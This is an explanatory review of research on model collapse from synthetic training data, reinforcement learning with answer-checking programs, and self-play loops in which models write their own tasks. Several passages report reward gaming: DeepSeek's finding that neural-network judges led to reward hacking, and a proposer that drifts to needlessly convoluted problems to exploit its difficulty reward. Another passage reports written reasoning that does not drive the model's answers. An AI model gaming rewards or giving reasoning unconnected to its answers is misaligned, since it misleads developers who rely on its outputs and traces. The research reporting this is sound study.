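A bounded error can still be permanent, because generated samples alone never bring the fit closer to the truth. Turgeman and Tirer find that adding real data to every batch does bring it closer, even if nobody can tell which samples are real. Any fixed share of real data eventually makes the fit converge to the truth, but a small share can make this too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the estimate of the mean converges at the same rate as with real data alone, and below half it converges more slowly. With equal-sized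 batches, halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds with real data alone, four times as many if a quarter of each batch is real, and about a quadrillion times as many if 1% is.

### Experiments with neural networks

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles in their main language experiment. After training on the real articles, the model generated a continuation for each 64-token block, and the next generation trained on the continuations. With no original data kept, average perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

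Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The narrowing may come partly from generating text with beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This made the training text less varied than random samples from the same model would have been. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

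Alemohammad and colleagues had run similar loops on image generators in 2023. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports that they compared three designs: training only on generated images, adding generated images to a fixed real set, and adding fresh real images every generation. Only adding fresh real images prevented degradation. In one test with a fixed set of real face photographs, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

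Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement and accumulation side by side. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. Replacing the old stories raised the error on unseen stories at every model size. Adding to them kept it level or lowered it. A pool that grows also means more training, so they ran a control in which equally large, fully synthetic sets replaced the old data. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, as the third column of the table predicts. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment measures drift from a fixed text and not from human writing.)

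Their results for other kinds of data were less uniform. When data accumulated, a model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed about as accurate, but a model that generates faces still got slowly worse. Its pictures kept major differences such as gender, but accumulation only slowed the loss of rare features such as glasses.

Individual skills may deteriorate even when a model's average score holds up. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) breaks down the GSM8K performance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by skill after training on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weak ones deteriorated.

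### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are about error on real data, and require that it rise at all, rise catastrophically, or rise without limit. Four others are that variety vanishes, that rare content disappears, that distinct kinds of content blur together, and that the model invents content unlike anything in the original. The eighth concerns how much additional data helps.

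The definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. The error of Alemohammad and colleagues' face generator doubled and then stabilized. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer co-wrote both the review and the accumulation paper, so the review isn't neutral, but it is right that the dispute is over the word "collapse". A developer would care about a doubled error under either definition. New definitions are still appearing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a significantly larger error than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

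Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. In their analysis, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Suppose the real data follow one straight-line rule and the synthetic data a slightly different one. With unlimited data, a fit to the mixture lands between the two rules, and its distance from the real one is proportional to the synthetic share p. The remaining squared error is therefore

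p² × error from training on synthetic data alone

Adding more data in the same proportions does not remove the error. "Strong" refers to this persistence, not to the error's size. When synthetic data makes up 1% of the mix (p = 1%), the error is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic data, and at 50% it is a quarter. A developer would notice the error at 1% only after reducing every other error to a similar size.

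This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who find that any fixed share of real data is enough, but the two papers assume different sources of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source whose error stays constant, such as an old model whose text remains on the web. Turgeman and Tirer draw each new batch from the latest model, so the synthetic data improve as the model does. The web contains text from both old and new models, so neither assumption fits it exactly.

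Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally suffer more when synthetic data differ substantially from real data, though this can reverse once a model has more weights than training examples. They count any difference from the real data as error, which suits the task of imitating human text. This works less well when the synthetic data are better than the original, as with solutions that a program has checked.

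### Filtering the output

A verifier changes the result because the outputs it keeps are no longer a plain sample of what the model would write. If it rejects errors more often than good outputs, the next training set can be better than the model's unfiltered output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting synthetic data in this way can prevent collapse, and analyses when it does. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a verifier and fresh real data as two ways to bring outside information into an image model's training loop, both of which earlier work had found to prevent degradation.

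Selection can also remove variety faster than random sampling does. Suppose a filter keeps only the half of a bell curve's samples nearest the centre, because they look most typical. Variance falls to about 14% of its original value in one generation. Refitting to 100 unfiltered samples each generation would take nearly 200 generations to lose as much. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which keeping only the high-quality images at each step also reduced diversity. A filter for correctness has the same effect when correct answers come mostly from easy problems, as in the earlier arithmetic example, or cluster in a few forms.

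Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether the kind of filter matters. They drew on experiments in which people learn a language from one another in a chain. Learners favour simple patterns, so a language that is only learned and passed on becomes simpler and eventually degenerate. If people must also use it to communicate, it keeps the distinctions they need.

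Guo and colleagues tested two seven-billion-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next started from the original base model and trained only on passages from the previous generation. One set of runs kept all the passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

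The researchers measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical form. In the unfiltered runs, it rose to 0.47 within three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise could have come from training on tidier text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already fully regular. Compositionality again rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The task-based filter sustained compositionality, but the random filter did not.

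So the benefit does not come from discarding data, and a loop can appear to improve for several rounds before it declines. Self-play can follow a similar course. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-round run in which accuracy peaked in round four. The evidence that communication is what preserves structure is weaker. The filter in Guo and colleagues' experiment was a larger model, which may contain information the smaller ones lack, and it rewarded clear expression of meaning, which is close to what the experiment measured. A scoring model from another family gave the same effect, so a quirk of the first scorer is less likely to explain the result.

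### Removing a model's own text

Another defence is to keep a model's outputs out of its training data altogether. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study this as a mathematical game. An opponent secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known collection and reveals valid strings one at a time. The generator wins if, from some point on, everything it writes is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without labelling them.

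Replay does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection. The generator can ignore any string it has written before, provided it limits what it writes early on so that enough other examples remain as evidence. If the number of examples needed depends on the language, replay can prevent the generator from winning a game it could otherwise win. With unlimited time and an opponent who eventually reveals every valid string, the generator can still win for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not for every larger collection. If it has to name a complete language instead of writing strings, replay can make it fail even with finitely many candidates.

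A genuine example may match something the generator has already written, in which case it no longer counts as evidence. The winning strategies resemble data cleaning, watermarking (hiding a detectable pattern in generated text) and output filtering. The results cover only validity. A generator can win this game by writing endless variations on one safe pattern, so a win doesn't rule out the loss of variety that collapse experiments measure.

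### Web text and current training

Schaeffer and colleagues object that replacement experiments are unrealistic because developers training base models have been keeping their existing data, adding to it and filtering it better. They therefore expect no catastrophic rise in error. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but leave open how much and how fast. That forecast fits the experiments above.

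Their objection is weaker for post-training, where loops often replace old data with new. STaR, like Guo and colleagues' experiment, restarted from the original model each round and trained it on only the newest data. The main safeguard here is checking the answers, and accuracy fell when Zhang ran a loop without that check.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests of synthetic text in base training. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models, with up to three billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. The training data were different mixtures of web pages and text from a seven-billion-weight model. Some of the synthetic text rephrased existing web pages, and the rest was new textbook chapters that took only their topics from the web.

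Kang and colleagues found that, with a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks did worse than pure web text. Rephrased text may work better than textbooks because it keeps the content of a human document, including its rare facts, while a generated textbook contains only what the model knows. The researchers projected that larger models would tolerate high synthetic shares less well, but tested this only up to three billion weights. They ran a single generation, so their results don't show whether the damage from textbook-style text would compound over generations.

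They made their synthetic text on purpose, whereas a web crawl picks up whatever people have posted. The effect of generated text from the web on base training is harder to measure, and so is its share of the web, because nobody can yet detect it reliably, as Turgeman and Tirer note. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in February 2024 that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of what people produce. That figure is nearly three years old, and it includes many words that never reach a public web page.

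Shumailov and colleagues expect this uncertainty to favour developers who collected web text before language models became common. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories already have such archives. An archive preserves rare material from before its cut-off date, but developers still need new text from people or records of events to cover anything later.

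## Training runs in which a program checks the answers

When a program can check answers, as it can for exercises with an answer key or code with tests, a training loop no longer needs old data to keep the model from degrading. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem.

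### One update

The most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt scores 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The update changes the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to the attempt's score. All the tokens in an attempt share one score because the program judges only the final answer.

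Rare successes count for more, so a single correct attempt out of 16 scores +3.87, while 15 correct attempts score only +0.26 each. This reduces the bias towards easy problems that comes from training on every correct solution. But if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, all 16 attempts will fail 44% of the time. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a long training run on a small model, drops problems where the attempts all succeed or all fail.

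The wrong attempts also help remove bad steps that appear in correct answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO makes a step more common only if it appears in a larger share of the correct attempts than of the wrong ones. Suppose a faulty step appears in one of the four correct attempts and six of the twelve wrong ones. Its scores add up to about −1.7, so the update makes it rarer, whereas SFT on the four correct attempts would teach the model to imitate it.

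Developers also limit how much each update can change the model. In *Scaling Up RL*, the objective gives no further credit once a token's probability has risen by 40%, or fallen by 20%, since the model wrote the attempts. The paper uses a very weak KL penalty, with β at 0.0001 instead of the 0.1 in the earlier example.

### From ReST-EM to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues tested a simpler loop on Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, resembles STaR without the hints. In early trials, hints had produced more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH collection, and the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem for each round of fine-tuning.

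Three rounds raised the larger model's accuracy on unseen MATH problems from about 35.6% to 41.9%. One round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop seems to have helped, although a difference of 1.6 points could be noise. On APPS, a smaller set of programming exercises, a second round lowered accuracy on unseen problems while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which Singh and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

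They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution per problem for about 5,000 problems. They found that the model's solutions worked better, and suggest that these were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would naturally write.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied GRPO on a much larger scale and without SFT first. Training started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The run had 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

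The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, length and accuracy both rose sharply, so some of the improvement came from computing for longer before answering.

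The model's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek added example conversations and other training stages to produce the more polished DeepSeek-R1. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge because it had found that doing so in large-scale RL led to reward hacking.

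### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test whether such gains reflect new ability or only greater reliability. If RL adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

They found the opposite. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The pattern held for models from two families and for mathematics, code and problems with pictures. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved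 at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. The sample of harder AIME problems was too small to support firm conclusions. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but tested this on only two problems.

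They concluded that RL of this kind mostly makes existing abilities reliable, as the theory of sharpening would predict. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning raised the small model's pass@k at every k they tested. They left open whether much longer RL would do the same.

Some experiments show no loss at large k. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k they tried. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of RL. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as evidence for sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly every problem at the start. But sharpening alone does not predict the rise in pass@256. Their better evidence is that the model's internal activity became no more useful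 for detecting reasoning mistakes.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces losses at large k to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before any correct attempt appears in the samples. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they cause no update, but updates from other problems still change the weights and can make the correct answer even rarer.

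An unchanged total can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During RL, the model became able to solve some of them, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems that it had been able to solve. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

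### Longer training and combined skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that the earlier runs were too short. They trained for longer on more varied tasks and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty so that training would not stall. Their model beat its starting point over a wide range of k, including on some problems where the starting model failed every time. The gains grew with more training and depended strongly on how well the starting model already did on a task. The similar run in *Scaling Up RL* took about 16,000 processor-hours for a model with only 1.5 billion weights. That model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model.

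Other researchers built artificial tasks to control what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. RL on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two. Neither imitation training on the same data nor RL on single functions taught it to do this.

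*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. RL on chains of three to five sub-problems helped only if the model had already seen some two-part chains during SFT. Being able to solve each sub-problem separately was not enough. In both experiments, RL extended an existing ability to combine parts, but the results conflict on whether RL can create that ability.

When a model already has some of that skill, the gains can be large. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with four billion weights scored 40.3% on three-part problems after ordinary RL and 69.4% after RL on two-part problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL raised success on unseen combinations of programming skills from near zero to 60–70%, but success stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

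Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and controlled everything the model had learned, so they could check each step it took. They trained a small model from scratch on an alphabet of 20 symbols with rules for replacing one string with another. For example, "ae" might shrink to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then used RL to reward the model for reducing a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. In the harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

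Before reinforcement learning (RL), the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after RL it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Early in training it mostly applied the single rules it knew, and later it combined them into valid shortcuts that it used repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning on correct attempts improved the model faster than RL at first, but the gains then levelled off and the model still made many invalid steps.

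They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model, on simplifying logical circuits. At four levels of difficulty where the step-by-step solution did not fit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that it had never been shown or needed in training, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

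These results are hard to explain as RL making known answers more reliable, because the starting model's samples contained almost no complete solutions. However, the length limit made the problems hard, and with more room the starting model might have solved many of them by the long route. RL added compressed procedures built from rules the model already knew. It produced few of these shortcuts when base training had shown the shrinking rules mostly one at a time instead of in chains.

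### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed how a base model writes its answers and measured how much of the gain from RL this recovered. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They first tested sharpening, using a sampling procedure that favoured answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, the same power as in the earlier table. This gave no consistent gain on AIME. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but taking the most likely token at each step scored 13.33%. On the 2024 problems it did no better than ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, an easier test, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, but RL reached 84.4%.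 The procedure only approximates true sharpening, and on AIME it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition, so a better sampler might do better.

Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid. At each position, both models rank the possible next tokens. If their top choices differ, the hybrid uses the RL-trained model's choice, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The top choices differed at about 4% of positions, and using the RL-trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain.

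| What writes the answer | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the RL-trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The RL-trained model usually starts its answers with "Alright", and the hybrid always did. That word alone recovered about a third of the gain, and the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points of accuracy. Most of these later tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and a few were pauses such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.48%, so the benefit depends on where the word appears and on the many less noticeable choices around it.

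The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, so borrowing four per cent meant about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. Each borrowed token also affected everything the base model generated after it.

With more attempts, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues would expect, and at k = 256 it solved 61.6% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. The hybrid solved 67.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model was 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its lead over the base model just included zero. When the RL-trained model wrote 92% of the answers in full and the base model wrote the rest, they solved only 61.5%, so the hybrid's advantage came from combining the models within each answer.

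The results suggest that RL taught the model to make better choices at particular points, while most of the work between them relied on skills it already had. If RL only strengthened the base model's existing preferences, using the base model's own top choices at the points of disagreement should have worked about as well as using the trained model's, but it recovered much less. The results also count against the idea that RL gave the model a wholly new ability to reason, since the base model wrote about 96% of the hybrid's tokens and could solve as many problems as the RL-trained model when given enough attempts.

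The hybrid also shows that RL can add something useful even when the RL-trained and base models tie at large k. The RL-trained model gave less varied answers than the base model, which may have lowered its pass@256. The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety and most of the RL-trained model's accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues point out that their results do not prove that RL created solutions the base model could never have found, or that the loss of variety caused the tie.

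Most of this evidence comes from one small model family. The researchers repeated the test at large k with Qwen3-8B and found a similar pattern. They tried a Llama model only on MATH-500, and tested the opening word and the rules for inserting "Wait" only on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model. RL added about nine points for that Qwen model, compared with 62 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so longer training of a larger model may add something different. The hybrid also takes a lot of compute to run, because it needs both models at every position.

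*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method that applies the idea during training. In one of every 16 attempts, an earlier RL-trained model supplies replacement tokens where the new model is confident in a choice to which the earlier model assigns a low probability. The earlier model does this only during the first 60 updates. The new model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than with standard RL.

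### Proofs of open problems

All these experiments used problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems also proved results that nobody had proved before, so the complete proofs could not have been in their training data. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both proofs included versions for Lean, the proof assistant that Moser and colleagues used.

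This shows that trained models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. It does not settle the dispute over RL, because one cannot tell from the proofs which part of training supplied the ability. A finished model has learned from a large mathematical literature in base training and been through several kinds of post-training, and it may then search for a long time. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), from The Quantum Insider, describes a system that found its proof of another open conjecture on the third day of a run. A long search with a reliable checker is much like pass@k with a very large k, where base models do comparatively well.

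New results can also rely heavily on known ones. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) objected that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. Such reliance is consistent with the experiments on combining skills. To find out what RL contributed, a laboratory would have to run the same search with the base model instead of the finished one.

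### Right answers with bad reasoning

A proof checker examines every step, but most RL of this kind checks only the final answer. In the string-replacement experiment, the program gave full reward to any correctly formatted solution that ended in the right symbol, even if some steps broke the rules. GRPO still made rule-breaking steps rarer because they were more common in failed attempts. It would not have discouraged a faulty step that led to the right answer as often as a sound one.

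The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting off a model's reasoning at different points and making it answer at once. If the answer hardly changes, the missing reasoning was not important. To test whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow, they also asked a second model to work out the answer from it, with and without the question.

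One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 40 tasks, including geometry and rearranging grids of numbers. The model's reasoning became less important to the answer in 19 tasks and less complete in 17. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference in 18 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and incomplete, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

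Reasoning that the model does not use isn't necessarily wrong, and a small model may not need to write anything down for a simple task. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where RL raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and the model may have needed to reason on those tasks. But text that has little effect on the answer could mislead a developer who reads the reasoning to find mistakes or signs of reward hacking.

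Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RL improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them and left accuracy about the same. This approach needs no expert examples, but it gives the model two more scores to exploit. For instance, reasoning passes the completeness test if the second model gives the same answer with and without the question, even if the reasoning leaves out necessary steps.

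## Self-play runs in which the model writes its own tasks

Most reinforcement learning with a checking program uses problems that people wrote or collected. A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves, because under GRPO the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Self-play can keep producing such problems. A proposer writes the tasks, a solver attempts them, and the developer trains both. In Go, the rules ensure that every game is valid and has a result, but a language model can easily write a task with no answer or several, so self-play with written tasks needs another way to ensure that each task is valid and has one answer.

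### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter for this job. A single model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. As proposer, it reads a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then produces a short program and an input. For example, the program might return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the input might be the list 3, 9, 4, 9. The interpreter runs the program and gets 4, which completes the task.

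The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use certain risky packages, and it runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same. A task that passes goes to the solver with one part missing. In some tasks, the solver has to predict the program's output. In others, it has to find an input that produces a given output. Many inputs can produce the same output, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input instead of comparing that input with the original. In a third kind of task, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

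A correct answer earns the solver 1. A valid task earns the proposer

1 − share of the solver's attempts that succeed

unless all the attempts succeed or all fail, in which case it earns 0. Zhao and colleagues reason that the solver has little to learn from a task at either extreme. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once pays 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times pays 0.125. The formula seems to favour tasks that are barely possible, but chance works against those. If the solver has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts fail about two times in three and the proposer earns nothing. On average, a task with success probability p pays

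(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.29 at 5%, peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and falls to 0.10 at 90%.

Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. The model gained 5.0 points in programming and 15.2 in mathematics, although every training task was a program. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 problems from human collections. The gain rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from RL on human-written problems. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning.

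"Zero data" means that this stage of training used no human-written problems or answers. The model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and people had built the interpreter and designed the three kinds of task. The researchers also supplied one seed program, which returns its input, but they note that the model could have started without it. The earlier training mattered a good deal. The code-specialised model began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The general 7-billion-parameter model ended with an average of about 46.8, level with the 46.7 scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its maker's own post-trained version. Part of the gain may therefore be skill that other post-training would also have brought out.

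*CompassPlay* (2026) reports an independent rerun with the same code-specialised model and three random seeds. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on programming tests and from 40.5% to 47.7% on mathematics. But a single run that trained only the solver, with no reward for the proposer, reached 55.0% and 48.0%. If that run is typical, most of the gain came from practising on checked tasks of the kind the model would have written anyway, and teaching it to write harder ones added about two points in programming and nothing in mathematics.

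### A majority vote instead of an interpreter

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter. They started with two copies of a base model, one as proposer and one as solver, and had the proposer write mathematics questions. A majority vote over ten of the solver's answers serves as the answer key. The proposer earns

1 − 2 × |agreement − ½|

where agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. A question pays 1 if half the answers match and 0.2 if nine in ten do, less a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agree.

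The researchers also ran Absolute Zero on the same base models. The table gives average scores after training. In the "untrained proposer" runs, the solver trained on questions from a proposer that had not been trained for the role.

| Model and tests | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 26.3 | 29.3 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
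| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 32.0 | 34.4 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B, mathematics | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-3B, general | 7.5 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 |

(The abstract of *R-Zero* gives the 4-billion model's gains as 6.5 and 7.5 points, while its tables show 7.4 and 4.8.)

R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics on all three models, but it had trained on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero had trained on programs. On the general tests, the two were nearly level for Qwen3-8B, and Absolute Zero gained far more on OctoThinker-3B, which descends from Llama. These results show that a loop can improve a model for a while without an interpreter, but they do not show that a vote works better than an interpreter.

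### Why long runs stall

R-Zero's gains did not last. In the fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 46.5, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. The votes used as answer keys also became less accurate. The researchers assumed GPT-4o was always right, and it agreed with the vote on 79% of a sample of questions from the first round and 63% from the third. The proposer's reward makes this likely, because it is highest when half of the solver's answers disagree with the voted answer, and such close votes are less reliable.

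Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. By the judgment of Gemini, used as a second judge, 71% of labels were correct when the smallest model began to decline, compared with 49% when the 4-billion-parameter model did. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also contributes. Their loop did even worse when one model played both roles. Its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct.

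Long runs can stall even with a perfect verifier. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using theorems in the proof assistant Lean. They chose 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate mathematics, and had the solver, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, attempt each one eight times per round. For each target the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related practice problem.

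When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer drifted toward needlessly complicated problems. The drift appeared after about four million generated outputs, so a shorter run would have missed it. The proposer began to write far more problems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the solver prove more of the target theorems. Over 80% of these problems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Such clutter makes a theorem harder to prove without making the proof more instructive, and the solver's success rate cannot distinguish this kind of difficulty from the useful kind.

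The remedy was a third role, the Guide, played by a copy of the starting model. It scores each practice problem for its relevance to the target and for how clean its statement is. The proposer's reward becomes

difficulty reward × Guide's score

so a hard but convoluted problem earns little. The difficulty reward resembles Absolute Zero's, except that the easiest 30% of problems in each batch also earn nothing. With the Guide, the length and form of the practice problems stayed close to those of the targets.

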